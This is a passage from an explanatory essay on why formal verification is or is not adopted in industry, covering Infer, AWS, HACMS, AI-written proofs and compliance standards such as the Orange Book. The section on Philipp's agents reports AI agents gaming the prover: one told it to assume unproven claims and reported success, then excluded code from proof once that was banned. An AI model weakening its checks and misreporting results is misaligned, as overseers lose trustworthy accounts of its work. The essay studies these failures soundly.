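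The developers gave two reasons for the change. An overnight report interrupted their current work and required them to remember how some other code worked before they could judge it. It might also concern code they had never touched, perhaps written by someone who had left the company. During review, developers were already thinking about the right code and had usually just written it.

This is some of the best evidence that poor fit can keep people from using a good tool, because the analysis didn't change. But the comparison was not a controlled experiment. The overnight list covered old code and the review comments covered new code, and a developer could reasonably put off fixing an old bug that may have gone months without causing trouble. The first trial was also very small.

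Another possible explanation is that Facebook required its developers to address Infer's reports. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) write in *The HACMS program* that developers had to do this before they could submit a change. But more than a quarter of the reports may have gone unfixed, in which case developers must have had some way to dismiss them.

By 2019, Facebook's developers had resolved more than 100,000 issues that Infer reported. They had also requested some of its features. In 2016, the Infer team was building a tool to prove that code had no data races, errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. The team planned to launch it in a year, but Android engineers who were about to reorganise part of the app heard of the project and needed help sooner. The team gave up on proving that no races existed and built a faster tool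 that found many of them. Developers made more than 2,500 fixes with it in the year to March 2018.

### What lightweight methods give up

Formal methods are "lightweight" when they check a design, or one property of a program, without trying to prove the whole program correct. The term also covers some kinds of testing against a precise specification, such as property-based testing. To test the sorting routine from earlier this way, a computer generates thousands of random lists, runs the routine on each and checks that the output is in order, with no number lost or added. The engineer still has to get the specification right but does not have to prove anything, and the same test still works if a colleague switches to a faster algorithm.

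The saving comes with a loss of assurance, which differs by method.

| Method | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | The real program, on generated inputs | An input that the generator never produced |
| Model checking of a design | Every reachable state of a model | Code that differs from the model; a larger system than the model covers |
| Infer | Certain errors in the real code | Other kinds of error, and some errors it misses |
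| Full proof | The program against its specification, for all inputs | A wrong specification or a false assumption |

AWS's engineers openly acknowledge the gap in the second row. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* says that when colleagues ask how they know the code matches the verified design, they answer "we do not know". The article also says that TLA+ does not help them predict some serious slowdowns, such as those that occur when delayed customers keep resending requests and add to the load. AWS has since narrowed the gap between code and design with a tool that compares a running system's logs with its model. This is still weaker than proof because the logs cover only what has happened so far.

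AWS still uses full proof, but only on a small scale. Brooker and Desai consider it worth the investment for critical security boundaries, such as the code that controls who may do what.

### HACMS and Dezyne

HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. It first gave professional attackers, called the Red Team, six weeks with the unmodified vehicles. The Red Team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took over a small quadcopter in flight.

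Researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved several properties of it, including that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in. Physical attacks were off limits, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

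The next test was harder and more realistic, since manufacturers can rarely replace all their software. The researchers used seL4 to separate the verified software from an unverified camera system, both on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. This time the Red Team started with full control of the unverified part. They wrecked the quadcopter's camera software during a flight but could not disrupt the flight controls. A safety pilot on the helicopter noticed no difference in how it handled.

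This is strong evidence that the methods worked against these attackers, and that verifying only the parts that protect the rest can be enough. It is weaker evidence of adoption, because DARPA paid for the work, specialists did the proofs, and the programme then moved on to studies of how other military systems might use the results. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs of correctness, which would give suppliers a reason to develop the skills. Without such a requirement, or liability or insurance rules, they expected full proof to stay too expensive for some industries.

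Verum Dezyne is a commercial product that engineers at ordinary companies use to design software for machines such as medical equipment. They write components in a language that resembles normal programming, and the tool automatically checks for problems such as deadlock, where parts of a system wait for each other forever. It then generates C or C++ code from the checked design, so nobody has to translate it by hand.

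Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, interviewed seven engineers from companies that use the method, including Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML. They concluded that the method does not disrupt existing processes, but their detailed results suggest that it shifted work between stages. Interviewees reported only minor changes to development and operation, less effort spent looking for defects, and much larger changes at the design stage. All seven found the method difficult to learn or use, particularly for complicated algorithms. Four said it scaled well, partly because they could split a large component into smaller ones and check each separately.

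Five of the seven also thought it possible to assess complex systems without formal methods, compared with 42% of the academics and other specialists in Garavel and colleagues' survey. Even so, these users all said that formal methods helped products reach the market faster. Unhappy customers may be missing from the sample, because Verum's management chose whom the researchers could approach and one of the paper's authors works for Verum.

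### How these cases differ from the failures

| Case | Who bears the cost of an error | What stays stable | Who pays for the method | Who needs the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Intel, which can't easily repair a chip after sale | The meaning of arithmetic | Intel | A specialist team |
| Railways | Passengers and the operator | The safety rules | The supplier and its customer | Specialists |
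| AWS design models | AWS and its customers | The main design, more than the code | AWS | Engineers, after some weeks |
| Infer | Facebook and its users | The errors to look for | Facebook | Its developers |
| HACMS | The military | The security properties | DARPA | Researchers |
| Full proof of a business program | Mostly its users | Often very little | The developer | Whoever maintains the proof |

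Formal methods are easier to justify when errors could do serious harm, but that isn't necessary. Most of the bugs Infer finds are much less serious than a train crash, yet Facebook could still justify looking for them because each report required so little effort from a developer. Adoption depends on the ratio between the two sides of the inequality, as the decision rule would predict.

At Facebook and Intel, the specification hardly changed, even though Facebook's developers changed the code thousands of times a day and Intel's designers kept changing the chip while the verification team worked on it. Computers repeated the checks automatically. Division means the same thing on every generation of chip, and a program should never crash because a value is missing. A payroll program with 3,000 pay rates is much harder to verify, because its owners keep changing what it is supposed to do.

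Where formal methods came into regular use, the organisation that paid for them also gained, through cheaper testing, faster systems or fewer failures. Intel, Amazon and Facebook took them up without any law requiring it, which suggests that a requirement is not always necessary, though managers at Amazon did encourage the work. In HACMS, somebody else paid, and excellent results alone did not give manufacturers a reason to continue.

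None of these organisations expected most of its programmers to write proofs. They gave that job to specialists, built it into a tool, or chose a smaller task that an engineer could learn in weeks. That may explain why the shortage of trained engineers, often cited in surveys as a barrier, did not stop them.

### Are these hand-picked successes?

These accounts are to some extent biased towards success, because organisations are more likely to publish a success than a tool they dropped, and people involved in the projects wrote most of them. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, covers a much broader range of uses, including railways, chip-making equipment and cloud security, with statements from industry representatives in Europe, Asia and the Americas. This range makes it hard to argue that formal methods work only in one unusual company or only where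 lives are at stake.

The cases collected by ter Beek and colleagues don't show how often formal methods succeed. They chose the cases based on their own "expertise and experience", and they wanted to persuade universities to teach the subject. A hundred successes could come from 120 attempts or from 10,000. To find the success rate, somebody would have to start with a list of companies that tried a formal method and check several years later how many still used it. Ter Beek and colleagues also complain that most software projects lack the discipline of other branches of engineering, so they are not claiming that formal methods have become normal.

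This objection applies less to Infer than to the other cases, because Facebook reported the failure as well as the success. Both happened at the same company with the same analysis, so neither a favourable choice of company nor a better tool can explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

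## Does cheap machine-written proof remove the obstacle?

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He gave three reasons. First, large language models (LLMs) were getting good at writing proofs, which would make verification vastly cheaper. Second, people needed a way to trust AI-written code, and a proof could spare them from reviewing it. Third, LLMs make unpredictable mistakes that an exact checker can catch. If a model writes a nonsensical proof, the proof assistant rejects it and the model has to try again.

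At the time, an expert still had to guide the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, completed many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager". Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. He suspected that the main limit would then be culture, because engineers would have to realise that the methods had become practical.

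If high cost kept engineers from using proofs, use should rise as the price falls, but this isn't a clean test because AI has also changed other terms of the decision rule. Attackers can use AI to find and exploit bugs, so developers have more to gain from a proof than they did in 2020. Developers can also use AI to look for bugs instead of proving that there are none. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using LLMs to find logic bugs (violations of the unwritten rules for how a program should behave), and the simplest methods worked best.

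### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a joint project with Theorem, a start-up that builds AI for verification. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by fuzzing them, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they fail.

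To fuzz a library, somebody first writes a small test program that takes whatever input the fuzzer generates and passes it to the library. The researchers turned these existing tests into theorems. A fuzzer can only try some inputs, but each theorem covers all of them up to a size limit:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers put in the code). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems covered 239 test programs. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof assistant called Rocq checked them.

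The Russian technology site OpenNET gives more figures in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs came to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the bugs, in the library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

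The project also included two proofs about what a program does, not just whether it crashes. Claude proved that compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard version. To test whether those rules were right, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of them, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 exceptions as known edge cases.

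EconoTimes reports that the work took "a few weeks", which is calendar time, not hours worked. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's post. If all of them had worked full time for four weeks, the total would be 60 person-weeks, or a little over one person-year. The seL4 proof took twenty person-years, but it showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than the no-crash theorem. A library that returned an empty answer to every input would satisfy that theorem. The reported time may also leave out earlier work on the tools.

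The guarantees are stated only for the chosen test programs, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory. They do not cover faults that involve several threads running at once, libraries loaded while a program runs, or hardware malfunctions. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove safe, so the figure of 123 libraries counts only its successes. Some of the code had to be changed first, so those proofs don't apply to the version people were already using.

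### Agents that write the program and the proof

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) write new security software and prove properties of it at the same time. The software includes encryption routines and code for secure connections. It is about 78,000 lines long, nearly all written by agents, in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The prover broke the specifications down into 49,280 claims and proved them all.

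A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI use. One of these, the quantum-resistant encryption scheme FrodoKEM, took six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about 240 working hours for a comparable version. Philipp lowers this 40-fold reduction to about 20-fold when he includes time spent reviewing and preparing instructions for the agents. He calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on one case.

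One serious mistake got past all the proofs. It was in the code for SSH, a protocol for connecting securely to another computer. The two computers must each calculate the same secret keys by combining the same values in the same order:

The standard: HASH(K, H, X, session ID)

The agent's version: HASH(K, X, H, session ID)

For this module, the prover checked only that the code would run without errors such as numerical overflow, which swapping two values doesn't cause. The opening exchange between the computers still worked because it didn't depend on their order. The mistake showed up when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independently written program.

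A stronger specification could have stated the correct order. But someone would have had to think to include it, and an agent that misread the standard once could easily have repeated the mistake there. The agents proved that some simpler components, such as the AES encryption routines, calculate the right result, but for every connection protocol they proved only the absence of run-time errors.

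The agents also cheated. In an early attempt, an agent that could not prove some claims inserted a command telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded whole sections of code from the proof instead. This weakens Kleppmann's third reason, because although a proof assistant will reject an invalid proof, an agent can pass the check by changing what it has to prove.

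### Machine-written models

The TLA+ models at AWS took engineers weeks to write. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which agents write such models without human help. The agents read a program's code, documents and bug reports, infer the rules it should obey, and write a model of how it behaves. The system compares the model with records of real runs and corrects the model where the two differ. A model checker then searches the model for broken rules, and the agents try to reproduce each problem in the real code.

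Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs. They have reported 89 so far. Developers have confirmed 68 of these and fixed 24.

One of the systems was MongoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Under the usual rule, a database reports a change as committed only after most servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be set to report it once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster but doesn't guarantee that the change will survive a failure. The usual rule would count this as a bug, but MongoDB's developers did it on purpose. The agents worked this out from the history of changes to the code and wrote a weaker rule. They could do so only because the developers had recorded the decision.

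### Why the specification becomes the hard part

To verify a database, its developers first have to decide what they want, for example whether losing a few seconds of data in a power cut is acceptable. Only then can anyone write a specification and look for a proof. AI has made proofs much easier to find, and checking them was already automatic, but a proof can be found and checked even if the developers chose the wrong property.

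The savings therefore depend on how much of the original cost was for proof. The hypothetical company used to illustrate the decision rule expected to gain $150,000 from a verification that would cost $300,000 and cause a three-week delay. Suppose AI makes the proof 40 times cheaper and cuts the delay to one week, but the specification still costs the same to write and review.

| Specification's share of the original cost (invented figures) | Specification | Proof | Delay | Total | Decision |
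|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $60,000 | $6,000 | $50,000 | $116,000 | Adopt |
| 40% | $120,000 | $4,500 | $50,000 | $174,500 | Refuse |

In the second row, the company would refuse even if the proof were free.

Some of the largest savings have come where most of the specification already existed. Anthropic could use tests that people had written for OSS-Fuzz, and Philipp's agents worked from published standards. Theorem reports using AI to translate 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq into Lean, another proof assistant, so it did not have to decide what the statements should be. The translation took about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, which Theorem reports as a 350-fold saving.

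An AI can write a specification too, but it may not be the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI's version made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

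Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test in which Claude had to model etcd, a program that coordinates groups of servers. Claude essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a well-known paper, and the result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Specifications of this kind written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on whether they matched the code. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have some interest in specification being difficult. But Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* also found that writing the "trusted base", the part a proof takes for granted, was harder than writing the proofs.

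Kleppmann foresaw this shift and still called it progress, because he thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. That is probably true of a no-crash property but less clear for a larger system. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the main code library behind the messaging app Signal. One is that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read old messages. Lean checks all 6.5 million lines of proof that the agents wrote, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, three times the length of seL4's code. Some of those lines describe the processor, so other projects could reuse them.

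### How to read "checked in Lean"

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what to test before believing such a claim. The post, from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, responds to 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code.

A reader should first check that the statement in Lean matches the one in words. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The blog shows a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

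Somebody also has to run the code. When Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the blog's author tried to compile it and ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

The next check is for extra assumptions, like those Philipp's agent inserted. Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, lists a tool that compares a finished proof with the theorem it was supposed to prove and checks that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean itself has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people can export a proof and check it with a separately written program, which is unlikely to have the same bug. Xena Project had no reason to believe that OpenAI's proofs would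 fail any of its tests, but in many cases nobody had run those tests yet.

For software, the reader also has to ask what the proof leaves out. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the verified properties instead of saying "formally verified software". For the three projects above, those descriptions would be roughly as follows.

| Project | What the agents proved | What the proofs leave open |
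|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB | Whether the output is right; threads; other ways into the library |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Signal's library has certain security properties | Whether the 26,000 trusted lines are right |
| Philipp, SSH module | The code has no run-time errors | Whether it follows the SSH standard; bugs in the compiler |

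Keles thinks this matters more now. When a proof took years, a researcher's reputation depended on having proved something worthwhile, and other experts examined the result. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those experts can read.

### Software without an exact specification

Keles is optimistic about formal verification overall but doubts that it can cover software close to the user. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a precise job, and a user interface to the seat, where good design depends on general guidelines, customers' wishes and taste. He thinks engineers can prove particular facts about user-facing software, but that there is no single definition of "correct" for them to prove.

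Philipp encountered this in his own project, which included a messaging program with a graphical interface. The program's drawing code was proven free of run-time errors, but no proof could express whether the interface was smooth or looked acceptable.

This objection limits how much of a program a proof can cover, but much can still be proved. Developers of an online shop can't define a good page layout exactly, but they can require that no customer ever sees another customer's orders. Payroll software has exact rules, but they keep changing. If most everyday software is like these examples, many developers would verify only small parts of it even if proofs took no effort.

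Keles also finds a bug report more convincing than a proof. A bug report describes one failure that a person can look at and understand, whereas a proof makes a claim about every possible input, and a mistake in any of the definitions it relies on may invalidate that claim.

### Have development teams changed what they do?

Keles writes that AI has already made formal verification mainstream, citing the growing number of start-ups, well-known developers who now discuss the subject, and large projects such as Anthropic's. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists recent announcements from three start-ups, and Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof of how an entire Linux program behaves. These examples show that companies are interested and that the technology works, but they don't show regular use.

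Lean (2026) reports more than 250,000 installations and 9,000 dependent software projects, and lists AWS, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. These figures measure acquisition, so they have the same weakness that Fichman and Kemerer found in sales data. They also include mathematicians and students.

A few reports come closer to everyday work. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had a Claude model write a formal version of another of the company's tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. VentureBeat reports that Theorem caught a bug that Anthropic's testing had missed, and Cheng and colleagues write that several companies have used Specula. All three examples involve finding bugs, which is also what persuaded AWS engineers to use formal methods, long before AI could write proofs.

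As of late 2026, AI has made proof much cheaper, and developers at some companies have used it to find bugs. These figures don't measure how many teams keep their proofs up to date as the code changes, so they neither confirm nor refute the cost explanation. It is also early to judge, since TLA+ took four years to reach seven teams at AWS and Kleppmann's prediction is one year old.

The 123 libraries could provide a better test. Anthropic and Theorem did the work, so the libraries' maintainers did not have to pay for it. But each proof applies to one compiled program, so a new release will need a new proof. If AI can produce that proof for a few dollars and the maintainers still don't get one, price was not what held them back.

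## What do studies of engineering standards show about when developers comply?

Developers have more reason to adopt proofs that take less work. Employers, customers and governments can also increase the benefit of adopting a method, by making it compulsory or by refusing to buy products made without it. They have tried this in software teams, military computing, aviation and the chemical industry, with very uneven results.

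### Ordering developers to follow a method

In 2002, Riemenschneider, Hardgrave and Davis published a study of a Fortune 1000 company that had never prescribed how its software developers should work. The company had created its own methodology, a standard series of steps for developing software, and wanted everyone to follow it. According to the University of Arkansas' *Resistance Is Futile*, the developers saw a presentation, trained for six weeks and then got written instructions to start using the methodology. Six weeks later, 128 of them answered a questionnaire about whether they intended to use it.

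The researchers used the answers to compare five theories: the technology acceptance model, an extended version of it, a model that builds on Rogers's attributes, a general psychological theory of planned behaviour, and a model of personal computer use.

| Factor, as the developer sees it | Theories that include it | Clearly predicted intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Five | Yes |
| Social pressure from people who matter at work | Three | Yes |
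| Whether use is voluntary | Two | Yes |
| Compatibility with existing work | One | Yes |
| Ease of use | Four | No |
| Having the necessary resources | Two | No |

None of the theories included all four factors that mattered. The result for ease of use is surprising, since difficulty is a common complaint about formal methods. Perhaps developers will accept a difficult method if they think it is useful, but these developers had also just had six weeks of training, which may have removed most of the difficulty.

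*Investigating Determinants of Software Developers' Intentions to Follow Methodologies* (Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider, 2003) found that developers who felt more obliged by management's order to use the methodology had a stronger intention to do so. But this was the weakest of the four direct effects, and the paper concluded that an order does not guarantee sustained use. Because the whole company received the order, the study could only compare developers who felt more or less bound by it, and can't show what would have happened without one. It also measured intentions, and people who have just been told in writing to do something may overstate theirs.

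Hardgrave attributed the resistance to the fact that a methodology can slow down individual developers now, even if it makes the company more productive in the long run. If the company pays people for their own output, following the methodology costs them money. "Positive consequences for the organization cannot offset negative consequences for the individual," he told the university's news service. A method therefore has to pass the decision rule for the person who does the work as well as for the company.

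*Predicting Acceptance of Software Process Improvement* (Umarji and Seaman, 2005) describes the same problem in programmes to improve how a company develops software. The extra meetings and reviews start immediately, while the rewards come later and are often intangible. Developers may also fear that managers will use the data they collect to judge them. Umarji and Seaman had not yet tested their model of acceptance, but they cite an estimate that between half and four fifths of such programmes last only two years.

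Hardgrave and Johnson's *Toward an information systems development acceptance model* surveyed 150 experienced developers about a different method, object-oriented development, which organises a program around units that combine data with the operations on it. Their model explained more than 60% of the variation in acceptance. According to Umarji and Seaman's summary, the main factors were again usefulness and social pressure, along with how much control developers felt they had.

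Fichman and Kemerer measured the assimilation gap among organisations by plotting, for each technology, the share that had acquired it by a given year and the share that had deployed it. The gap between the two curves was moderate for relational databases and for fourth-generation languages, which let programmers write common business functions in less code. It was much wider for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which help engineers draw up designs and generate code from them. Fichman and Kemerer expected wide gaps for technologies that are hard to learn and more valuable when many others use them, because organisations buy these early in the hope that everyone else will follow.

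### The Orange Book: a standard that required proof

Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people without security clearance to share a computer that sometimes held classified information. Experts advised that no existing technology could make this safe. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Defense Department responded. The department first paid researchers to build secure operating systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria, evaluate commercial products against them, and let vendors compete. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed a product that aimed for the top class.

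The criteria came out in 1983 in a document known as the Orange Book. Each class included the requirements of the classes below it.

| Class | What it added, roughly | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret", which the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
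| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the design fits the model | 4 |

Only 4 of the 76 evaluations were at A1, and the counts include repeat evaluations of new versions.

Even A1 required a proof only about the design, not the code. Drafts had included a higher class, A2, which required proof down to the source code, but the tools of the time could not verify that much code. The usual model had two main rules. A program could not read information above its clearance, and it could not write to a file with a lower classification than the information it was handling. The second rule was meant to stop a malicious program from copying top-secret data into a file that anyone could open.

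The Orange Book's developers expected vendors to start at C2, move on to B1 and then do the "real work" at B2 and above. Staff at the evaluation centre called B1 training wheels. But by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or higher.

One reason was how long evaluation took. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, began development in 1984 and received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. A draft had named IBM's security product RACF as a likely C2 system, but RACF was rated C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought ensuring this would slow the system too much. A 1988 entry in an online forum for vendors and evaluators defined "security relevant" as "anything which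 the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Products went out of date in the meantime. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, began studying an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full field tests did not start until late 1989. By then the hardware it ran on was slower and more expensive than Digital's newer machines, it could not connect to an Ethernet network, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, later listed the system among his mistakes and said that "nobody wanted a system that secure", in a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Learning from the Mistakes of 50 Years in Cybersecurity*.

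The sales figures support him. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first A1 system. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so the company gave up further formal work. Government agencies would ask for strong security in a call for bids and then waive the requirement. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to data than about leaks, and had no clearances for the labels to enforce. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems also made foreign sales difficult.

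Demand was weak partly because the security model did not fit ordinary work. Lipner explained in his talk that somebody logged in at the top-secret level could not simply answer a secret email. They had to log out and back in at the lower level, or somebody had to make an exception to the model. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military messages, a system based on the model proved almost unusable. People could work if there were enough exceptions, but each one weakened the security guarantee.

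In 1987 the government instead required agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2 or higher, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks this worked, because it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. There were 20 completed evaluations across all classes in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight, with a peak of 17 in 1994. But most of the increase was at B1 and included many repeat evaluations. C2 evaluations rose from 12 to 20, and no vendor started a new system at B2 or above.

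Even the successful part of the scheme had doubtful benefits. By the late 1990s, people who looked for flaws in commercial products had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the people running the scheme's American successor said that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added the C2 features without the scheme.

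The Orange Book shows that a requirement can get companies through an evaluation, but it is much weaker evidence that a requirement makes products safer. No general rule forced agencies to buy A1, so we also can't tell whether it would have succeeded if one had.

### Aviation: compulsory certification, optional proof

An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, and manufacturers normally get its software approved by following DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. The standard sets requirements according to the worst effect a failure could have. Software whose failure could cause a crash (Level A) has to meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only minor effects (Level D) has to meet 26. By complying, the manufacturer avoids losing all sales of the aircraft, a loss that would outweigh almost any cost of compliance.

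Much of that cost is testing. Suppose software allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At Level A, tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. So software can meet the objective with most combinations untested.

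A supplement called DO-333 allows manufacturers to use formal proof for some objectives they would otherwise meet with tests or reviews. They must show that the method never reports that a property holds when it does not, and justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about a program relies on a model of the processor.

Whether proof is worth paying for can depend on whether the regulator accepts it in place of tests. Suppose a manufacturer must spend $2 million testing individual routines, and proving the same properties would cost $1.5 million (both figures are invented). If the regulator accepts the proof instead, the manufacturer saves $500,000. If it still requires the tests, the proof adds $1.5 million to the bill. Intel's engineers made a similar calculation when they used proof in place of testing on the Core i7.

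Airbus did this before DO-333 existed, replacing tests of individual routines with proofs for some of the software on its A380. Manufacturers do not have to publish how they met each objective, so it is hard to say how many others have followed, but use still seems limited. The study in which aerospace interviewees complained of getting no certification credit came out two years after DO-333, and many experts still named certification as a problem in 2020. Manufacturers already have the staff and equipment for testing, and they know the authorities will accept the results. A proof may save money, but the first company to submit one probably has to explain it to an inspector who has never assessed one.

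Neither the Orange Book nor aviation regulation made proof the normal choice. The Orange Book required proof for an A1 rating, but few customers had to buy A1 systems. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, but they let manufacturers choose between proof and testing.

### Responsible Care and symbolic adoption

Companies may also write their own standards. The American chemical industry did so after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

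The programme told companies which practices to adopt but set no targets for results. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

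To find out whether members cleaned up faster than other companies, King and Lenox used emissions reports that factories have to file with the US government. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each by the size of spill that would trigger emergency rules. One pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each factory with what would be expected for its size and type of product:

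relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

They also put the differences on a common scale, so a chemical plant could not look clean just because it was small or made something harmless.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In two of the four main statistical models, they improved more slowly. In the other two, which compared each firm or factory with itself over time, membership had no significant effect. Those two models could detect a change only in the small minority of firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not speed up their improvement.

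The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a report covering only members could have made Responsible Care look like a great success. After 1990, improvement sped up among non-members rather than members. The programme may have drawn attention to firms outside it. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than others, or improved in ways that emissions data don't capture, such as worker safety.

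King and Lenox's explanation is symbolic adoption, in which an organisation writes a standard into its documents without changing its practice. Membership gave a company some of the industry's respectability, and if something went wrong, the company could say it had followed accepted practice. It could get these benefits without polluting less, as long as outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort. The whole industry would suffer if the programme failed, so each firm could leave the work to the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this free riding as a general weakness of self-regulation.

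The emissions data can't prove that companies only pretended to comply, because a company that sincerely followed all 100 practices would show the same result if the practices did little to reduce pollution. Inspections would address symbolic adoption, but an ineffective standard would need to be improved. Somebody would have to visit the factories to find out which problem it is.

Software companies adopt standards symbolically too. Orange Book evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower evaluation classes, and vendors hired people to write them. Lipner says these documents served to satisfy the evaluators, not to guide the developers. On some early military projects, the programmers got so far ahead of the formal specification that colleagues wrote it from the code. A proof about such a specification might still have found mistakes, but it could not have guided the design.

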